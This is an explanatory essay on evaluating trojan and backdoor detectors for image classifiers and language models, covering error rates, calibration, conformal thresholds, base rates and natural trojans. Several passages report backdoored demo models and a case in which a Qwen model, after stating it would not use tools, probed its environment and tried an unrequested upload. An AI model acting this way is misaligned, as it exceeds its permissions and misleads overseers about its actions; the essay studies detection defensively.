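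Microsoft's scanner for language models seems to resemble the detector with a blind spot. It flags a model if the best candidate trigger changes the similarity score of the model's answers by more than 0.5. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the change was close to zero for all five trojaned models the scanner missed in the main test, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

The carmaker should also ask for the score itself, because scores that get the same verdict can differ in how strongly they suggest a trojan. With equal bell curves, a score of $x$ has a likelihood ratio of $e^{d(x-d/2)}$. A pass at the 10% threshold has a ratio of about one sixth overall. But a score just under the threshold has a ratio of 1.3, which is slight evidence that the model is trojaned, and a score at the clean average has a ratio of about one fifteenth.

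### Why TrojAI changed its main metric

TrojAI's first main metric, cross-entropy, was closer to what the carmaker needs because it rewards accurate probabilities. Reese and colleagues explain why the programme replaced it with the AUC. The early detectors were often right when any probability of at least 0.5 counted as an alarm, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities to improve their cross-entropy, and soon learned to clip them, replacing any very high or very low probability with a more moderate limit.

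Clipping a detector's probabilities can lower its cross-entropy substantially. For example, suppose a detector classifies 95 of 100 models correctly and always gives a probability of either 0.999 or 0.001. Each of its five mistakes adds 6.9 to the total penalty, and its cross-entropy is 0.346, which only just meets the target for the first round. If its probabilities are clipped to 0.95 and 0.05, each mistake adds 3.0 and the cross-entropy falls to 0.20. The probabilities are now more accurate because they match how often the detector is right, but the detector is no better at finding trojans.

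There is a good case for the change to AUC. Calibration is much easier to repair than ranking. Anyone with enough labelled models of the right kind can convert a detector's scores into calibrated probabilities, but a conversion that keeps the scores in order can't improve the ranking. Cross-entropy also rewarded work that had little to do with trojans, such as finding the best limit for clipping probabilities, and a few confident mistakes could outweigh good results on the rest of a small test set. Probabilities calibrated for a collection in which half the models are trojaned would still need correcting for a buyer's base rate.

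But a buyer usually has no labelled models to repair the calibration with, and the AUC doesn't show how bad it is. Huster and colleagues report both AUC and cross-entropy, and call cross-entropy strictly the harder metric because it measures calibration as well as accuracy. In the August 2023 round for game-playing agents, their classifier ranked 89% of pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than always answering 0.5. In the question-answering round, it had a lower AUC than the best competitor, 0.97 against 0.99, but a better cross-entropy, 0.25 against 0.34. A buyer who used the probabilities without correcting them would have done better in that round with the detector that had the lower AUC.

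The difference between AUC and cross-entropy matters even when a detector has failed. In the object-detection round of February 2023, the standard version of the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.52 and a cross-entropy of 1.14. A version that didn't subtract a reference model had an AUC of 0.55 and a cross-entropy of 0.71. Both were close to guessing, but the standard version was often confidently wrong, which is more dangerous for anyone who acts on its output.

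A detector can rank models perfectly and still give poor probabilities. In the language-model round of April 2024, the detector that looked for unusually well-memorised text had a perfect AUC but a cross-entropy of 0.28. That is hardly better than the roughly 0.29 expected from a perfectly calibrated detector with an AUC of 0.95, assuming its scores for clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width. In one of the malware rounds, another team's weight-analysis detector had an AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97. Reese and colleagues attribute such results to occasional high-confidence mistakes.

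The AUC can also stay high when a threshold no longer works. Suppose all models from the carmaker's supplier, clean or trojaned, score one standard deviation higher than the benchmark's models, perhaps because the supplier trains them for longer. The AUC on these models is still 0.95, but the threshold that gave 10% false alarms on the benchmark now flags 39% of clean models and 98% of trojaned ones, so the likelihood ratio for an alarm falls from 8.5 to 2.5. If the scores were one standard deviation lower instead, the detector would miss 48% of trojaned models, and a pass would only halve the odds of a trojan.

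The most useful published result for the carmaker would be the two error rates at a stated threshold, with the number of models used to calculate each. Cross-entropy does not provide these either, because it combines calibration and ranking into one average.

### Error rates that researchers have measured

Yan and colleagues give both error rates for the three detectors they first tried on 140 TrojAI sentiment classifiers. Half of the classifiers were trojaned, so the published percentages correspond to the following counts.

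| Detector | Clean models flagged | Trojaned models caught | Likelihood ratio, alarm | Likelihood ratio, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 3 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 19 | 0.19 |
| DBS | 12 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Weight classifier | 0 of 70 | 48 of 70 | Unlimited | 0.31 |

A pass from any of these detectors is weaker evidence than the carmaker assumed, since it lowers the odds of a trojan about fivefold at best. DBS and the weight classifier caught the same number of trojans, so a pass from either lowers the odds by about the same factor. But an alarm from DBS multiplies the odds by 4, while the weight classifier raised no false alarms in this test.

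If the results had included only the trojaned models, DBS and the weight classifier would have looked equally good. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all papers on defences test only on trojaned models and report no false-alarm rate, although most models that people check are probably clean. A detector could get a perfect catch rate by flagging every model. Without the false-alarm rate, a buyer can't calculate the likelihood ratio for either verdict.

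False-alarm rates can be high enough to make a detector useless. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) tested several detectors on image classifiers, including networks that recognise German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 trigger-inversion detector, flagged 20% of the clean sign classifiers. It flagged 75% of the sign classifiers trojaned with a chessboard-pattern trigger, so for these trojans an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 3.75. But it flagged only 20% of those whose trigger was a pattern blended into the image, the same rate as for clean classifiers. For these trojans, an alarm and a pass each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither verdict changes the probability that the model has such a trojan.

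A low false-alarm rate in a paper can also depend on information that a buyer doesn't have. In the same tests, K-Arm, a faster trigger-inversion detector, caught every trojan in the sign classifiers with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers had to set its threshold by hand, and chose the one that caught the most trojans while keeping false alarms at that rate on each dataset. To choose a threshold this way, the carmaker would need to know which of its models were trojaned. Xiang and colleagues call this kind of help unrealistic.

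### How many models a test needs

An observed error rate of zero doesn't mean that the real rate is zero. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of real rates that fit the observed count. Its upper limit for 0 false alarms among $n$ clean models is the rate $p$ at which such a lucky result would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.025$$

For the Microsoft scanner's 13 clean models, this gives 24.7%. The table shows the interval for this and three other results.

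| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner, false alarms: 0 of 13 | 0% | 0% to 24.7% |
| Microsoft scanner, misses: 5 of 41 | 12.2% | 4.1% to 26.2% |
| PICCOLO, false alarms: 3 of 70 | 4.3% | 0.9% to 12.0% |
| Weight classifier, false alarms: 0 of 70 | 0% | 0% to 5.1% |

According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft said that the scanner flags trojans reliably with few false alarms. The scanner's results are consistent with this, but also with a scanner that flags one clean model in five. At the less favourable end of both intervals, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 0.738/0.247, or about 3. A pass has a ratio of 0.262/0.753, or about 0.35, so it lowers the odds of a trojan roughly threefold instead of the eightfold that the raw counts suggest.

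The ratio for an alarm from the weight classifier also drops from infinity to about 13 if the false-alarm rate is 5.1% and the catch rate is as observed. For PICCOLO, uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 90.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for the scanner, because the formula assumes the models are independent. Bullwinkel and colleagues made most of their trojaned models by repeating each combination of base model, task and fine-tuning method with three random seeds. The 12 trojaned Phi-4-mini models in the main test therefore came from one base model and four fine-tuning methods. The scanner caught all 12, but this is weaker evidence than catching 12 unrelated trojans.

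To show that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester needs 368 clean models with no false alarms, or 299 if the tester wants only an upper limit with 95% confidence. Even a detector with a real false-alarm rate of 0.5% would get through 368 clean models without a false alarm only about one time in six, so the tester would usually need many more models.

Most test sets are far too small to measure a low false-alarm rate. TrojAI's first test set had about 50 clean models, and no false alarms among 50 would leave an upper confidence limit of 7.1% on the false-alarm rate. Even the March 2021 test set, with 504 models, had only about 250 clean ones. Pooling rounds can help. Reese and colleagues report that the Purdue team tested PICCOLO on 1,907 clean models, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point. But they summarise the result as an AUC of around 0.9,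 and the false-alarm rate can't be worked out from that.

The AUC is uncertain too. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.95 measured on 50 clean and 50 trojaned models has a margin of error of about 0.04. If the scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches a third of trojans at an AUC of 0.91 and more than four in five at 0.99. The carmaker therefore cannot rely on the AUC to estimate how many trojans the detector will catch at a strict threshold, even if it knows the shape of the curve.

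### Setting a threshold with few clean models

The carmaker doesn't have to take its threshold from the benchmark. It could train $n$ clean sign classifiers with the same architecture as the supplier's model, run the detector on all of them, and see where the supplier's model ranks. The rank p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of clean models that score at least as high as the suspect})}{n+1}$$

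If the suspect is clean and comparable to the others, it is equally likely to hold any rank among all $n+1$ models. Flagging it when $p$ is at most 5% therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for any score distribution. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a method that uses ranks to limit error rates. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would rank at least this high, not the probability that this model is clean.

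With $n$ clean models, the p-value can never be lower than $1/(n+1)$. For ten clean models that minimum is about 9%, so the carmaker could never flag a model at the 5% level. It would need at least 19 clean models for a 5% false-alarm rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

This limit is an average over all the sets of clean models that the carmaker might have trained. If the carmaker trains 99 clean models and flags any suspect that scores higher than all of them, the false-alarm rate averages 1%, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that its particular set gives a rate above 3%. With 19 clean models, the average is 5%, and there is the same chance of a rate above 14.6%.

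In some later TrojAI rounds, the public training set had only one clean model and one trojaned model. Reese and colleagues say the aim was to test whether general detectors could adjust to a new kind of model from a single example, as they might have to in practice. With one clean model, the lowest possible rank p-value is 50%, so a detector has to get its threshold from another source, such as earlier rounds or the suspect model itself.

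The outlier test from the team in San Diego adds up the suspect model's own last-layer weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the highest value and the next one by the full range. Suppose a classifier with five classes has sums of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 4.1. The gap is 1.5 and the range is 2.0, so Q is 0.75. This exceeds 0.71, the usual 5% limit for five values, so the test flags the model.

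The carmaker could run this test without any other models, but it couldn't be sure that the false-alarm rate was 5%, because the usual limits assume normally distributed values. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in last-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets, and suggest using a large collection of clean and trojaned models to set a better threshold.

### Detectors with a false-alarm limit

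Xiang and colleagues built a conformal threshold into a detector for whole image classifiers. It relies on the idea that a reliable trigger also affects the model's answers to images close to the ordinary ones. The detector works as follows:

1. Take one correctly classified image from each class and add random noise to it many times (1,024 in the experiments).
2. For each image, record the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class.
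3. Average these shares over the images. The highest average is the model's score. For a clean model with four classes, it should be close to a quarter, but a trojan raises the share of the attacker's target class.
4. Train clean models of the same architecture on a small set of trusted images, and calculate their scores in the same way.
5. Flag the suspect if its score is high enough compared with theirs.

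The researchers usually trained 100 clean models. These had less training data than a normal classifier, so some scored unusually high, which made the threshold too strict. The detector can therefore ignore the $m$ highest scores, and in the main experiments the researchers ignored up to a fifth of the scores.

They prove a limit on the false-alarm rate, which varies with the particular clean models used. For $N$ clean models and a chosen level $\alpha$, the rate is statistically no larger than a random number from the distribution

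$$\text{Beta}(m+l+1,\; N-m-l), \qquad l = \lfloor \alpha(N-m+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The average of this distribution is $(m+l+1)/(N+1)$. With 100 clean models, a level of 5% and no scores ignored, it is 6/101, or 5.9%. There is still up to a one-in-twenty chance of a rate above about 10%. If the detector ignores the 20 highest scores, the average rises to 25/101, or nearly 25%.

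Even with no scores ignored, the average is above 5% because the detector's p-value differs slightly from the usual rank p-value and can reach zero. The difference matters more with few models. With ten clean models and none ignored, the detector raises an alarm at the "5%" level whenever the suspect scores higher than all ten. That would happen to one clean model in eleven, so the carmaker's false-alarm rate would be about 9% rather than 5%.

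On German traffic signs, the detector flagged no clean models. With no scores ignored, it caught 75% of models whose trigger was a small square, 80% of those with the blended pattern and 95% of those with the chessboard pattern. Ignoring a fifth of the scores raised the first two rates to 90% and 95% and left the third unchanged, still without false alarms. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the same setting flagged 25% of clean models, about what the limit allows. Using ten clean models instead of 100 changed the catch rates little on most tests.

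The paper also guarantees that the detector will catch certain trojans. If $\Delta$ is the size of the change that the trigger makes to an image, the guarantee applies when

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $s$ is the highest score that still passes, and $\pi$ measures how reliably the trigger works when noise is added. The guarantee thus covers triggers that change an image slightly and work reliably under noise. On traffic signs, it covered at most 15% of the models with a square trigger, because the square changes the image too much. The guarantee would therefore be of little use to a carmaker worried about sticky notes, although the detector caught most of these models in practice. The detector does not work on some subtle triggers that differ from image to image.

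The false-alarm limit rests on the assumption that normal clean models tend to score lower than the clean models trained on little data. Xiang and colleagues found this in all four of their datasets. The carmaker would have to assume that it also holds for its supplier's clean models, and could check this only if it had some of those models.

Few other detectors come with such a limit. *IDEA* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that operate graphical user interfaces and compares it with six earlier methods. As published, none of the six specified a false-alarm limit that holds for a finite number of calibration examples. But the researchers gave every method a conformal threshold in their experiments, so developers could add such a limit to many existing detectors. *IDEA* checks individual steps while an agent runs, so its limit does not apply to a verdict on a whole model. Bullwinkel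 and colleagues chose not to use conformal prediction in their work on the Microsoft scanner, giving up formal guarantees for a method that can handle large numbers of models.

Conformal prediction can limit misses instead, if the calibration examples are poisoned. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) does this for individual training examples. Its limit on the share of poisoned examples missed holds if new poisoned examples are comparable to those in the calibration set. To get a similar limit for whole models, the carmaker would need trojaned models comparable to one its supplier might deliver, and it has none.

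## How common trojans are and which models count as clean

Even with exact error rates, the carmaker could not work out how likely its model is to be trojaned, because that also depends on the base rate. So far it has used an invented base rate of one in a hundred. If the real rate were one in ten thousand, a model that set off the detector's alarm would be far less likely to be trojaned.

### The base-rate fallacy

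People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a positive result by the test's accuracy and ignore how rarely the thing they are testing for occurs. Computer security faced this problem long before trojan detectors existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a computer system that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. A detector that caught all 20 and flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms a day, so about a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector's usefulness more than the share of attacks it catches does.

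*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one attack for every 100 harmless cases. A detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate then raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches, although its ROC curve looks excellent. The researchers found this base-rate fallacy in 3 of 30 papers from leading security conferences. They also surveyed the people who wrote those papers, and 77% of those who replied thought the fallacy was common in the field.

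They advise researchers to report precision, the share of alarms that are real, together with the share of attacks caught. But they warn that precision is misleading if attacks are much more common in the test data than in reality, as trojans are in TrojAI. The carmaker's detector catches 85% of trojans with a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its precision is 89% on a benchmark where half the models are trojaned and 8% if one model in a hundred is trojaned.

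For such cases, Arp and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four kinds of right and wrong verdict into one number between −1 and 1. But the coefficient also depends on the share of trojaned models, so it doesn't solve the carmaker's problem. For the same detector, it falls from 0.75 on the benchmark to 0.24 when one model in a hundred is trojaned. It is safer to take only the error rates from the benchmark and combine them with a separate estimate of the base rate.

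### Correcting a benchmark probability

A detector's probabilities need a similar correction. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on TrojAI, where half of the models are trojaned, and gives the carmaker's model an output of 0.9. Among benchmark models with that output, the odds of a trojan are 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the detector's output raises the odds by a factor of 9. If one in a hundred models like the carmaker's is trojaned, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%.

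In general, if $p$ is the detector's output, $\pi_0$ the share of trojaned models in the collection used for calibration and $\pi$ the base rate for the buyer, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

The table applies this to three outputs from a detector calibrated on a benchmark where half the models are trojaned. The last column uses the carmaker's threshold, which has error rates of 10% and 15%.

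| Base rate | Output 0.1 | Output 0.9 | Output 0.99 | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.2% | 50% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 8.3% | 50% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.89% | 9.0% | 118 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011% | 0.090% | 0.98% | 1,176 |

If one model in 10,000 is trojaned, a detector would have to output 0.9999 before a trojan was as likely as not. Few detectors can justify such an output, because a test on a few hundred models cannot show whether the output is wrong once in 10,000 times or once in 500. If a team has clipped its detector's outputs at 0.95 and one model in a thousand is trojaned, even the highest output means the probability of a trojan is only 1.9%.

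The correction deals only with the changed mixture. If there is also a distribution shift, the factor of 9 is wrong as well.

### Confirmed cases

There is very little evidence about the real base rate of trojans. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not then appearing in the wild. They also reported that experiments using TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems.

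Attackers have distributed harmful model files. Reese and colleagues mention files in a model repository that contained malicious code. The harm comes from ordinary program code packed in the file, and the network's weights may be normal. A malware scanner is the right tool for such files, and they don't count towards the base rate of trojans.

Researchers have also published tampered models as demonstrations. In one, PoisonGPT, they gave an altered model a name very similar to a familiar one to try to get people to download it. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a Qwen model that tries to steal passwords and other credentials when a user asks it to summarise the day's meetings. The Gaperon models, with their Latin triggers, are also public. These examples show that planting a trojan is feasible and can be quick, but not how often attackers do it. Counting them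 would overstate the base rate for a buyer whose supplier has announced no trojan.

Opportunities for tampering are better documented than trojans. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code. They also describe researchers at the security company Wiz gaining unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, a large model hub. An attacker with the same access could have altered those models. Neither incident is known to have involved a trigger.

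### Trojans that nobody finds

A count of confirmed trojans includes only those that somebody looked for, recognised and reported. A well-made trojan is less likely to be counted than a clumsy one, and a company that finds one in its own product may prefer not to report it.

Suppose investigators test $n$ randomly chosen models with a method that catches a share $s$ of trojans, and they find none. If the base rate is $\pi$, they should have expected to find $n\pi s$, and the probability of finding none is roughly $e^{-n\pi s}$. This is below 5% if

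$$\pi > \frac{3}{ns}$$

so the investigators can rule out only base rates higher than that. If they test 1,000 models and catch 85% of trojans, the limit is 0.35%, or about one in 280. If they catch only 10%, it rises to 3%. If every attacker has made sure that the trojan passes, $s$ is zero, and no number of clean results sets any limit.

Counting alarms without confirming them doesn't work either. The carmaker's detector would flag 10% of a collection with no trojans and 10.75% of a collection in which one model in a hundred was trojaned. To tell the two collections apart, the investigators would have to know the false-alarm rate on ordinary models to within a fraction of a percentage point, but most published tests leave it uncertain by several points.

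Investigators can also overestimate how common trojans are if they examine only models that already look suspicious. The base rates in the table are therefore hypothetical, and nobody has measured which is closest to the true rate.

### The suspicion against a Qwen model

A case from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to confirm a single trojan. It concerned Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), people had downloaded the model more than three million times in the two months since its release.

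Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) summarises the accusation by Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for catching malware downloads. In its written reasoning, the model ruled out using tools, but it then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

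Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere reran the prompt, the model wrote a normal rule. If the prompt had contained a trigger with a high attack success rate, the second run should have produced another upload, but a single rerun can't exclude a trojan that works only occasionally.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought the latter more likely. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains how training could produce it. Companies train such models on thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for completing each one. If the simulations regularly stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do so by default. The Beijing address is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was deliberate, since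 a harmless habit learned at Alibaba might well lead to the same address.

Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the security company tried to investigate the incident by replaying it 64 times. A newsletter article, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), gives the results. Check Point supplied the recorded command, stopping just before the address, and let the model complete it. The 64 completions contained 52 different addresses, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine.

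In another experiment, Check Point began the replay earlier, around a step that checks for two standard transfer tools, curl and wget. Reversing the order of the two names changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl.

The varied addresses are good evidence against a trojan that always sends data to one fixed address in this situation. They are weaker evidence against a trojan that starts an upload and leaves the model to generate the address. The sensitivity to word order is consistent with an unstable habit, but a planted behaviour could also be unstable.

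Check Point acknowledges that both experiments began after the model had started to use a tool. They therefore can't show how often the model starts an upload that nobody asked for. Measuring that would require giving the model fresh tasks. If it happens once in 100,000 runs, a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Wes concludes that the evidence supports an attempted unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model until someone investigates further. This is sensible, because a company can restrict a model's actions without first establishing whether anybody planted the behaviour. The Qwen case shouldn't be counted as a confirmed trojan, though it doesn't show that the model is clean either.

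Users of a popular model may make billions of calls, so even behaviour that occurs once in a million calls will occur thousands of times. People will notice and report the cases that look like espionage, whether or not the model is trojaned.

### Screening a hub and judging one model

The operator of a model hub faces Axelsson's problem on a large scale. If a hub holds a million models and one in 10,000 is trojaned, the carmaker's detector would flag 85 of the 100 trojaned models and about 100,000 clean ones. At an hour per alarm, checking them all would take about 50 people a full year.

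If the detector still caught 85% of trojans, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0085% for half of its alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the detector on about 35,000 clean models without a false alarm, more than three times as many as all of TrojAI's rounds contained.

Arp and colleagues recommend looking only at the part of the ROC curve where the number of false alarms is manageable. For this hub, that would be a tiny strip at the left edge, so nearly all of a published AUC comes from thresholds the hub could never use.

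Hub operators who use trigger inversion could have software test each recovered trigger on new inputs and dismiss the alarm if the trigger does not work. This would remove many false alarms with little effort, but natural trojans would pass the check.

The carmaker has one model to judge, so a false alarm would lead to only one investigation. It can therefore accept a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would be unworkable for the hub. It also needs the base rate for models with an origin like its own model's, rather than the hub's average, which covers anonymous uploads, student projects and models from large companies.

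Origin can make a large difference to how common malware is, as Arp and colleagues show for Android apps. About 80% of the more than 11 million apps in one collection came from Google's official store, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus programs had flagged came from Chinese app markets. The collection's overall malware rate would be misleading for apps from either source.

The share of models on a hub that are trojaned can also differ greatly from the share of downloads that contain a trojan. A thousand trojaned copies that hardly anyone downloads would considerably raise the share of models but barely change the share of downloads. One trojan in a model as popular as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would mainly raise the share of downloads.

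### How often clean models look trojaned

Natural trojans, which clean models learn from ordinary training data, cause some of a detector's false alarms. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army could then hide a base from the model by building a soccer field on it, and the field would work much like a planted trigger.

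To find likely cases, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in each of TrojAI's first twelve rounds. They called a clean model a "candidate" if at least half of the detectors in its round judged it wrongly. Between 1% and 14% of clean models were candidates, depending on the round. Across all twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models were candidates, or about 7%.

Chance would not easily explain this. If three teams' detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 10% and made their errors independently, at least two would flag the same clean model only 2.8% of the time. The detectors therefore probably reacted to something that these models had in common. It was not necessarily a natural trojan, because detectors that use similar methods can also share a flaw.

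The researchers then checked each training setting for unusual values among the candidates by comparing them with 10,000 equally sized random groups of clean models. In the February 2021 image round, the only unusual setting was the strength of adversarial training, which exposes a model to altered images to teach it to resist them. Candidates had most often received the strongest version. The evaluators had hoped this training would reduce false alarms, but it may have caused some.

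In the text-sentiment round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections the evaluators used. Those reviews may have led to natural trojans, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on them. None of these patterns appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no trouble. Reese and colleagues did not establish whether the candidates contained working triggers, so the 7% is not a measured rate of natural trojans.

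A second study looked for triggers directly in the road-sign classifiers of September 2022 by optimising patches to make each model misread signs in a consistent way. The researchers tried three patch sizes and two positions, in a corner of the image and on the sign itself, with five random starts for each. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did.

Large patches worked on both clean and trojaned models. A large patch in the corner was so prominent that it effectively became the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign reached very high success rates only in trojaned models, and many of those patches were rediscoveries of the planted trojan. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger.

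Once the researchers removed patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned models looked similar. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs generally did much worse than optimised patches. The weaknesses were therefore real, but they were less reliable than trojans and took deliberate effort to find.

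Reese and colleagues concluded from this study that natural trojans did not seem to have distorted the programme's scores. Yet in their lessons from the whole programme, they say that such weaknesses often led to false alarms. The choice of round may partly explain the difference. Only one of the 108 clean models in the September 2022 test set was a candidate, against 14% of clean models in the worst rounds. The patch study shows that natural trojans did little harm in a round with few shared false alarms, but it does not show what caused the shared false alarms in other rounds.

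A third study tried to measure natural weaknesses without searching for patches. The researchers trained a model on more than a million satellite images and asked whether its errors depended on irrelevant facts such as the time of day. For one kind of building, let $p$ be the error rate in $n$ images taken within a certain period, $p'$ the error rate in $n'$ images taken outside it, and $p^*$ the error rate in both groups together. The score is

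$$S = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

A score above 2 or below −2 would normally count as a real difference. For military facilities, the comparison between images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and all others gave −14.3. The researchers picked the most extreme of many possible periods, but that alone is unlikely to produce a score that far from zero.

The score measures how certain it is that two error rates differ, not how dangerous the difference is. If the error rate is 30% on 200 images and 15% on 2,000 others, the score is 5.5. With ten times as many images and the same error rates, the score rises to 17.3, although the weakness is no easier to exploit. The researchers left it to future work to check whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms.

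There is no comparable count for large language models. Reese and colleagues found very little earlier research on natural trojans in these models, and their own experiments examined planted ones. In those experiments, the models' attention to the planted trigger word was unusually high. It is unknown whether a natural trigger has the same effect, so high attention cannot yet be used to tell natural trojans from planted ones.

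### Two meanings of "clean"

TrojAI calls a model "clean" if nobody planted a trojan in it. The carmaker might care more about whether a small sticker can make its model misread a stop sign, even if nobody planted that weakness. The same detector has different error rates depending on whether it is scored on finding planted trojans or on finding any weakness of this kind.

An example with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Of the 10,000 models from earlier, one in a hundred is trojaned. Suppose that a small sticker works on 15% of the clean models, and that the detector flags 40% of the clean models the sticker works on, because it sometimes finds the natural trigger.

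| Type of model | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trojan | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Nothing planted, but a small sticker works | 1,485 | 594 | 891 |
| Nothing planted, and no small sticker works | 8,415 | 396 | 8,019 |

If "clean" means that nobody planted a trojan, the detector flags 990 of 9,900 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it means that no small sticker works as a trigger, the detector flags 396 of 8,415, or 4.7%. Switching from the first definition to the second raises the probability that an alarm is correct from 8% to 63%.

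A pass is much less reassuring about small stickers than about planted trojans. Of the models that pass, only 0.17% have a planted trojan, but a small sticker works on about 10%. Models vulnerable to a sticker are much more common to begin with, and the detector misses more than half of them.

There are good reasons to ask only whether somebody planted a trojan. The carmaker can use the answer to judge whether to trust the supplier and whether to worry about other models from the same source. Evaluators can also label their models with near certainty. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent, and they defend the benchmark's labels by arguing that planted triggers are far more reliable than natural ones. If every exploitable weakness counted, almost every image classifier would fail, because a large enough patch works on nearly all of them.

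The case for asking whether any trigger works is that a car that misreads a stop sign is equally dangerous whatever the cause. An attacker who finds a natural trigger can use it without having had access to the model's training. The carmaker can also test whether a trigger works on its own model, as it did with the printed patch, but it can't learn what the supplier intended by experimenting with a sticker.

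This claim needs a precise limit, however. The carmaker could require, for example, that no sticker covering less than 15% of a stop sign works more than 80% of the time. Finding one such sticker would disprove the claim, but the carmaker still couldn't prove it by searching and finding none. Evaluators would have the same problem if they labelled a benchmark this way. If they searched for natural triggers with the same methods as the detectors, they would label a model clean whenever they and the detectors had both missed its trigger.

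The two claims also differ when an attack fails. A model with a planted trojan that never works is trojaned under the first claim and clean under the second. The carmaker could safely install that model in a car but would have good reason to stop buying from the supplier.

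## Calculating a probability for one deployed model

Suppose the carmaker also wants an open-weight language model for the voice assistant in its cars. It has chosen a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another company fine-tuned for conversations with drivers. The carmaker has run Microsoft's scanner on the model, and the model passed. The carmaker now wants to know the probability that somebody planted a trojan in the model.

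The error rates come from the main test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which the scanner missed 5 of 41 trojaned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The base rate of one in a hundred is again an assumption, because nobody has measured how common trojans are.

### The posterior after a pass or an alarm

With the observed miss rate of 12.2% and no false alarms, the odds of a trojan after a pass are

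$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.122}{1-0} \approx 0.0012$$

which is a probability of about 0.12%. At the pessimistic ends of the 95% intervals, a miss rate of 26.2% and a false-alarm rate of 24.7%, the posterior rises to 0.35%.

| Error rates | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 0.12% | 100% |
| Pessimistic limits | 0.35% | 2.9% |

The 100%, which corresponds to infinite odds, is an artefact of testing only 13 clean models. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, nearly caused a false alarm because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

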